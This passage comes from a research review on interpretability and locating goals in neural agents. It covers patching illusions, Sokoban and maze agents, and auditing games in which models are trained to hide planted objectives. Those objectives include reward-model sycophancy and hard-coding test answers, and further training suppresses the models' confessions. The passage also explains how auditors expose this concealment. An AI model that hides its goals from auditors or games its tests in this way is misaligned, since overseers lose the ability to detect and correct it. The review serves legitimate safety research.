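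All the information reaches the output through H3. H1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and H2 is connected but dormant, meaning it never varies. Suppose a run with x = 1 is patched from a run with x = 5, along the direction that combines H1 and H2 equally. The patch splits the difference of 4 in H1 between the two units, so H1 becomes 3 and H2 becomes 2, while H3 is still 1. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the value the network uses. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that H1 and H2 together represent x.

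Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common in language models. Each layer of these models contains a wide block of units whose activations pass through a single weight matrix. Many directions in those activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the matrix's output. In GPT-2, an early language model, they found an illusory direction for the task with two names. It appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that its layer contributed almost nothing. They also showed that patching along one direction is nearly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

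Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as facts about the geometry of a network's activations, which a good method ought to discover. They also argue that the test for illusions is faulty. The test involves removing the part of a direction that the next weights ignore and patching along the rest. The direction is classed as illusory if most of the effect disappears. When the test is applied to H3, the unit that actually carries the signal, only 20 per cent of the effect remains, and the output changes from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

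That figure depends on scaling. If the researcher rescales the remaining part back to length 1, as Wu and colleagues report that the original code did, patching along it restores the full effect. (They write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but with their own numbers the output is 5.) Even then, the test in the example fails to pick out the unit that matters. Without rescaling, the misleading direction through H1 and H2 keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the genuine one does, and with rescaling both keep all of it.

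Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. In the disputed layers, patching along the learned direction changed the model's answer to the predicted one at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although the model solves 91.6 per cent of these problems. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, which can narrow a lot without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. This weakens the case that the problem is common, but it doesn't affect the three-unit example, where patching can produce a perfect result without changing the unit that the network uses.

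### Harmless and harmful departures

The misleading patch and setting the light sensor to zero both put the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching often does this. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r, with one run at the rightmost point and another at the top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured departures from the natural range in language models under three common methods, including a form of distributed alignment search.

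Some departures are harmless, such as those in directions that have no effect on the later layers. A departure is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B, and the network answers A. But for one such input, the answer comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for all natural inputs of either class, so the experiment reveals nothing about how the network recognises A, even though it seems to.

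A patch may also have effects that the chosen tests miss. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing the context to the same network. After the patch, the network still answered A when that number was below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it answered C, which an unpatched network would not have done. Someone who changed a model's goal-relevant state and checked the result in only a few situations could miss a change like this.

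They also trained the rotation to keep patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced departures from natural activations without reducing accuracy, as long as the added requirement had a small weight. However, the requirement applies equally to harmless and harmful departures, and they had no general way of telling the two apart.

### Planting a hidden pathway

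Nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she", to match the noun earlier in the sentence.

Each planted unit responds to one direction in the activations of a later layer, and switches on only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest value any of their test sentences produced. The pathways therefore stay off during ordinary runs and the model's answers don't change, but an intervention can push the activations over the threshold. After each successful intervention, they repeated it with the pathways switched off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong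 mechanism.

The researchers planted four kinds of pathway. Three, when active, drive at least one unit outside its usual range. The fourth spreads its influence over 128 existing units and keeps each within its usual range, so that only the combination of activations is unusual. The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

The table shows how well three detectors distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

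| Detector | Pathways that push units out of range | Pathways that stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the patched activations from the nearest natural ones | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restrict each later unit to its natural range, and see how much of the decision disappears | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| First move later activations towards natural combinations, then do the same | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

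Distance was often worse than guessing, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones where the researchers intervened. This may be because a small push can trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism needs a larger one. Looking at the later layers worked much better for the first three kinds of pathway, partly because the detector is designed to pick up exactly the kind of activity those pathways produce. The fourth kind is therefore the informative test. On the pronoun task, no detector reliably found in-range pathways in Qwen2.5-7B, and Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

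Distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. When it learned its direction on the modified models, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the three out-of-range kinds. Gradient descent can settle on any direction that produces the right output, and the planted route was easier to use than the model's own. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most about 7 per cent in GPT-2 but reached 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from about 96 to 88 per cent.

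These pathways were artificial, so the experiments don't show how often real models contain them. To find out, Liu and Chen applied the range-restricting detector to unmodified models. With standard methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on out-of-range activity. They then made the search harder by excluding the direction it had originally found and the direction in which the activations varied most. In the larger Pythia model, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range activity. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

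Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on activity outside the natural range. These 49 are only possible wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody planted anything there to provide the answer.

The low rates elsewhere are some evidence against hidden pathways that push units out of range, but a model could have many pathways that stay in range and still show a low rate. In the modified models, the same measurement detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent when it stayed in range.

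### Stating the assumptions

The assumption that a patch works only through the mechanism under study is an exclusion restriction. Lin and Liu, whose audit found no paper with a section on identification assumptions, call it pathway exclusivity. They list it among the assumptions that interpretability papers usually leave unstated:

| Method | Assumptions behind its causal claims |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal route; the patch activates no dormant route; the measured output reflects the property of interest |
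| Distributed alignment search | The match between network and algorithm survives intervention; the search finds a genuine match and not an accident of optimisation |
| Probing followed by ablation | The information is in a few units or directions; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that information |

The last assumption about patching is especially important for claims about goals, because an agent that misses the coin after a patch may have stopped detecting the coin while keeping the same goal.

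The audit also suggests that criticism can change practice. In their sample of 30 papers, Lin and Liu judged that all six on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into separate features, used a validation score in place of an argument for identification. So did all three on causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search. Only two of the seven on activation patching did, which they attribute partly to the published work on illusions. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and the coders often disagreed.

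Lin and Liu propose that authors who use causal language should say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and number their assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, they should test it, analyse what happens if it is somewhat wrong, or describe the evidence that would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu admit that such sections could become boilerplate, but some of the assumptions are testable, and if a paper named pathway exclusivity, reviewers would have a reason to ask for Liu and Chen's check.

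Other researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Barez and colleagues list "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six orientations in the field, distinct from the aim of understanding a network completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model that is good if it helps people predict and control the network, and the right one depends on what they want to know. Méloux and colleagues think this view partly settles the dispute over illusions, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful for control even if the network never uses it without intervention.

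A developer who finds a direction that stops a model from blackmailing people can use it whether or not it is related to the original cause. But if she wants to know what the model steers towards without intervention, she needs an explanation of its ordinary runs. Two explanations may fit every test so far but predict different behaviour in the next situation, so she needs to know which is true to predict what the model will do there.

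## Agents whose internal goal signals have been studied

Researchers have looked for goals inside several agents that had not been given a secret goal, including a maze solver, players of a box-pushing puzzle and a language model that moves around a grid. In each they found activations that track a target or the route to it. But a network can represent where its target is without that representation determining what the target is. Changing the representation could then redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as moving the pin on a taxi's satnav would misdirect the driver without changing where the passenger wants to go.

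The corridor shows the difference if we put a gem at the opposite end from the coin. Let c be the coin's side and d the gem's side (+1 for right, −1 for left), and suppose the agent goes to side

w·c + (1 − w)·d.

The values c and d represent where the objects are, and w determines the agent's target, which is the coin when w = 1 and the gem when w = 0. The table shows where a coin-seeking agent goes after each of two edits.

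| Coin and gem | No edit | c set to −1 | w set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin right, gem left | right | left | left |
| Coin left, gem right | left | left | right |

In the first row both edits send the agent left, so testing only that arrangement would not show whether an edit had changed the agent's goal or its information about the coin. In the second row the edits have different effects, which distinguishes the two explanations. The edit to c still reveals something about the goal's content, because an agent that ignored the coin would not respond to it, but it does not show where w is. If the agent always seeks coins, w may be a fixed property of the weights, in which case comparing activations between runs would not reveal it.

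### Cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. They first observed its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner, the researchers could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would. They concluded that the agent has at least two goals and that which one it pursues depends on the situation. They also suggested that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, but the evidence for this is thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent.

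About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly lines up with the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of those 11 channels with values from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

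The 11 per cent suggests that the channels carry more than the cheese's position, and a control experiment supports this. Replacing the 11 channels changed the agent's move probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese's position differed and 0.88 per cent when it was the same. Replacing 11 random channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Only the chosen channels were sensitive to the cheese's position, but replacing them had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the position was the same.

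Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the edit often failed for places far from the route to the top right corner. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 3 per cent of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

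Another experiment helps show what these activations represent. The researchers recorded them in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent then usually behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Subtracting the same difference in another maze worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. This suggests that the subtraction did not remove the agent's interest in cheese, since that should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent seek cheese more.

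They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze that has a path to the extreme top right with the same maze without that path. Adding the vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. Such a signal would be closer to w, but the vector could equally represent that a path to the corner exists.

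The study's evidence about what the agent's goals are comes mainly from the forks, where the agent's choices revealed two goals. The evidence about where the network represents them concerns part of its record of the cheese's position, and the edits show that the agent uses that part. Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but in the terms used for the corridor, they found c and not w.

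### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has no built-in model of the game but seems to plan ahead. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet did far better than probes that used the board itself. This suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the plan.

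The researchers then built two sets of 200 levels, one with a short and a long route for the agent and the other with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan the long route. In the last layer, this worked 98.8 per cent of the time for the agent's route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route, while random directions of similar size worked 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the agent's plan is in those activations. But an edit counted as successful only if the agent also solved the level, so the successful edits changed the routes but still left the boxes on the targets.

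Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on another agent of this type, using harder levels, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They measured how well each probe predicted the agent's future behaviour and how often editing the activations along the probe's direction changed that behaviour as intended. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

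| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row is the closest to a goal, since it concerns which target the agent will fill next. The probe could partly predict this, but editing along its direction rarely changed the outcome. The network may not use the information in that form, or the probe may have found a poor direction to edit.

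Later work on the same network makes the second explanation more plausible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 held parts of the plan. Directly editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. They think the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a piece of information. To check the 59 plan channels further, they erased what each had stored from the previous step. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels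 erased.

The researchers also traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights respond to boxes and targets in the image and start short path segments beside them. Others extend these segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a segment and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

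On this account, the agent pushes boxes to target squares because certain weights start a path at any pixel of the target's colour. Those weights are the same on every run, so they are a candidate for w. One could test this by making them respond to a different colour and checking whether the agent then pushes boxes to squares of that colour, wherever they are.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They argue that the plan activations resemble a value function, because they carry positive and negative signals along possible routes and determine which route the agent takes. However, they had earlier looked for a representation of each plan's value without finding one, and had concluded with low confidence that the agent does not choose between plans by comparing predicted values. The evidence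 that the agent plans is much stronger than the evidence about what it values. Boxes always had to go to targets in training, and these experiments, unlike those that moved the coin in CoinRun, did not separate targets from a rival goal.

Internal evidence does clarify two smaller questions about the content of the agent's goals. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's segments meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. An observer might infer that it dislikes walking, since it lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the plan activations do not fall with the length of a route. The agent also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time to plan rather than because it enjoys circling. In the 2024 experiments, its plan improved faster while it circled, and giving it six idle steps first removed about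 three quarters of the early circles.

### A language model on a grid

Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, which learned one task each, a language model can receive a new goal with every prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave it a grid as text, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for walls, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. It reasoned briefly before each move.

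The model made the best possible move 97.3 per cent of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time in 15-by-15 ones. It always did so in open grids, and did so 66.6 per cent of the time in dense mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that incidental features of a grid do not drive the model's behaviour. But the test may miss a directional bias. If goals were equally often on the left and the right, a model that was better at moving right would do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, so the average difference would be about zero.

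In grids where a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached G. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. But their prompt also explained how keys and doors work and stressed that a door requires a key, which might have been enough to make the model pick up keys. The results show that something besides the stated goal influences where the model goes, but they do not show what it is.

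Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the prompt and again after the model had finished reasoning. They trained probes to predict from these activations whether each cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A non-linear probe was right for about 70 per cent of cells overall. In 11-by-11 grids it was right for 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The non-linear probe found 83 to 99 per cent of goals and 72 to 100 per cent of agents, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Its best guesses for their positions were off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest grids. It was poor at finding walls. The activations thus contain a coarse map, but the reported controls do not include a network with random weights, which might preserve some of the same information from the prompt.

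The model's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time, and an average of 57.9 per cent of its mistakes would have been correct if the map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, the map may match the moves only because it resembles the true grid, and the researchers' other figures make this hard to rule out. A map of what the model believed should explain its moves better than the true grid does, but this one did not. In 7-by-7 grids, about 9 per cent of moves were right only in the true grid and about 1 per cent only on the map, while in 15-by-15 grids both shares were about 13 per cent. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

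Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves at once. The best got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning did better, with all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases. The accuracy of the map fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after. Reasoning therefore seems to shift the activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the next action. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes were not solving the maze themselves. However, random guessing is a weak baseline for long sequences, because a probe could beat it by repeatedly predicting the same direction.

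Arghal and colleagues intervened on activations only in preliminary experiments on 7-by-7 grids. They moved the agent or the goal so that the best move changed, then patched activations from one version of the grid into the other. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the words that describe the grid or at the last position before the model's answer. Patching the grid description amounts to editing the grid in the prompt, and patching the last position may only copy a decision the model has already made. Patching at the end of the prompt, where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model can still attend to the grid description while it reasons, so it may not need that copy of the map.

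The probes therefore show where some information about the goal's position can be decoded, but not where the model represents its goal, or even that it uses the decoded map. Both versions of each grid included the instruction to reach G, so even a successful patch would have changed the represented position of G, not whether the model was trying to reach it.

### What a decoded goal has to do

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretability methods alone cannot establish that a model has beliefs or desires. They discuss four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for a representation to count as a belief. The representation should generally be accurate, fit together with the system's other representations, work in the same way across subjects, and guide what the system does. One probe that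 seemed to detect whether a model took statements to be true failed on statements containing a negation, so what it had found was not general enough to count as a belief. The corresponding condition for a desire is that the system tends to act in ways that would bring about the desired outcome if its beliefs were true.

A state that guides behaviour can still be misidentified. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for a particular purpose. A lawyer may act in court on the assumption that her client is innocent but refuse to bet her savings on it. An observer can tell the two apart only by changing the stakes and the evidence. The useless key raises a similar problem for goals. The model might approach the key because it tends to collect keys, because it predicts a door, or because the prompt drew attention to keys, and a probe that reads the key's position would give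 the same result in all three cases. Researchers could separate them by removing the explanation from the prompt, stating in the prompt that there are no doors, or making the detour longer.

Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience. Certain fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers had studied how their brains respond to signals applied to the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that signals from prey reach a much smaller part of the body. When the researchers applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

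Other philosophers give more weight to internal evidence. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but complete access to their internals. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, but doubt that they provide most of the answer. The maze study needed both kinds of evidence, because the agent's choices at the forks showed that it had two goals, but only the edits showed which activations helped it pursue one of them.

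A goal must guide behaviour across situations, and a researcher could test for this in the grid agent. She would keep the grid the same and change only the instruction, from "reach G" to "reach K". She would then find activations after the instruction that differ between the two runs, and copy them from the second run into the first. Next, she would copy the same activations into "reach G" runs on new grids, with G, K and the walls in different places. If the activations hold the goal, the model should go to K wherever it is and find an efficient way round the walls. If they hold only K's position, it should head for where K was in the original grid. Copying in random activations of the same size should do neither.

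She would also need to show that the model uses this state when nobody intervenes. She could remove the state from an ordinary run and ask the model where G is. If the model can no longer answer, it may have lost its information about the grid. If it still answers correctly and avoids walls but no longer heads for G, the removed state is much more likely to have been what made G the target.

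## Audits of models with deliberately planted goals

Mini and colleagues concluded that their maze agent had two goals, but they had no known answer to check this against. In an auditing game, researchers create a known answer by training a goal of their choosing into a model, then ask someone who doesn't know the goal to identify it. The auditor only has to say what the goal is, so winning is not evidence that she could also find where the model represents it.

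### A model trained to please its graders

Samuel Marks and others ran an influential game of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Reward models learn to imitate human ratings and then supply the reward when developers train a language model. Reward models make systematic mistakes, such as giving high ratings to a feature that users dislike. Marks and others trained a language model to aim for whatever reward models rate highly, mistakes included, which made it a fitness-seeker in the terms of the behavioural selection model. They then trained it to hide this aim.

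Four human teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams had several techniques, and that one way to find the goal was to inspect the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations. Two other techniques from the same exercise need no access to the model's internals. In user sampling, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message. In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

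The game showed that auditors could discover this goal, but four teams were too few to estimate how often they would. If the teams worked independently, three successes out of four are compatible with any true success rate between about 19 and 99 per cent. Human teams also can't play again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 project by Trenton Bricken and others, therefore reran the game with AI agents as auditors.

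### Fifty-six models with known secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each in four ways, which gave 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others, such as giving only favourable feedback to Anthropic's researchers or leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances.

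The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the intended behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations of a fictional model, PRISM-4, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4. At this stage, the models trained on demonstrations confessed in response to about 9 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on documents in response to about 51 per cent. The researchers next trained the models on answers with any confessions removed. A stronger version of this training, which also penalised the original confessions, reduced the rates to about 1 and 2 per cent respectively in the models they described in March 2026.

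The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and use one other tool, and it ended by listing ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if a language model acting as judge decided that any of the guesses captured that behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, on many prompts at once | 58.0% |
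| User sampling, on many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the model's answer), on many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, on one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only collect text from the model, without using its activations. Five other tools read or change activations, and their effect depended on how the model was trained. With the weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models trained on documents, but changed it by less than one percentage point for models trained on demonstrations. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for the document-trained models and 3.8 points for the demonstration-trained models.

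Examining a model's internals helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of proposed laws on AI, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about them, and succeeded in eight runs. Text completion on many prompts was more effective, succeeding in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the activation tools helped, but user sampling did. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

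A tool can find useful evidence and still get a low score. One model wrote programs that just stored the expected test answers, and its autoencoder features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In economists' terms, this is closer to a poor estimator than to a failure of identification, because the agent had evidence pointing towards the answer but didn't follow it up.

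### Equally strong behaviours, unequal scores

Some planted behaviours may be easier to find because the models display them more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this when they planted three harmless quirks, such as a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted their seven training methods so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

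They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on directly trained models, 16.3 per cent on models that had learned the quirk by imitating a directly trained model's answers, and 10.8 per cent on models that had learned it during a stage of their original training rather than afterwards. Mixing in unrelated data, which mostly removed the traces of narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues had found, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times.

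An auditing tool's score therefore depends on how a quirk was trained into the network as well as on the quirk itself. Assuming that planted goals are always easier to find than natural ones may not correct for this, though sometimes they are easier. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), for example, asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs often exposed planted false facts, because the training documents had presented those facts as surprising.

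But planting can also make a goal harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 publicly released models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, lowering their scores on a test of conversation to 85.7 per cent of the untouched model's. Retraining that restored more of these abilities also tended to improve the results of a simple method for translating activations into words. So nobody knows whether to adjust a score on planted goals up or down to estimate the score on natural ones.

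### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested activation-reading tools on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. Their system, CHIVE, samples a model's answers to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags unexpected behaviour. It then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

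In one case, Gemma-3-27B generated explanations of the code randomNum(10, 2), which produces a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly gave the largest result as about 9. The code misleadingly named its two inputs "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers contained the mistake.

To evaluate the tools, the researchers gave an AI agent the original conversation and a description of one edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They had run the edit, so they knew the answer. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). The table shows how well each agent ranked edits that caused a change of this size above those that didn't, where a score of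 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The agents did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that did not.

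The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would not affect the behaviour.

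Karvonen and colleagues suggest that similar tools do better in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning often makes a model represent something absent from the prompt, which stands out. A natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually caused by something in the prompt that anyone can read.

The tasks also differ in that an auditor in a game has to think of the right hypothesis, while CHIVE's agents only had to judge one. The researchers doubt that this difference explains much, at least for specific behaviours. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older models to guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. In each case, both models had the right answer among their first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time.

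### Why a tool that adds nothing does not prove non-identification

CHIVE measured how much a tool helps an agent that already has the conversation. Identification would fail only if two networks could produce the same conversation and internal readings but respond differently to the edit. The experiment did not look for such pairs. The activations may contain the answer even if the tools failed to extract it or the agents failed to use it.

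Anyone with the model's weights can answer every question in the test by editing the prompt and running the model. Karvonen and colleagues prohibited this, along with steering and patching, because it would amount to looking up the answer. They don't know how well a perfect reader of activations could do on the test.

Activations from a single run may not be enough to support causal claims. Suppose that the coin in the corridor is on the right and unit 1 holds the whole goal. The coin-seeker and the right-goer would then both have activations of 1 and 0, so even a perfect tool for reading activations could not predict which of them would respond to a moved coin. A large network may not have this problem, because it has many more activations and some of them might distinguish the two goals. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations are inherently insufficient for causal claims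 or current tools are not good enough.

CHIVE is also only indirect evidence about goals, since most of its behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices. Developers use these tools to ask questions such as whether a model knew that its code concealed misbehaviour, and a model may represent such things more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues still conclude that causal claims based on the tools' outputs should be treated as only suggestive for now.

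Fine-tuning can provide information that a limited set of prompts does not. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the trainable weights. They hypothesise that a model learns the behaviour more readily this way if it already has a hidden tendency towards it.

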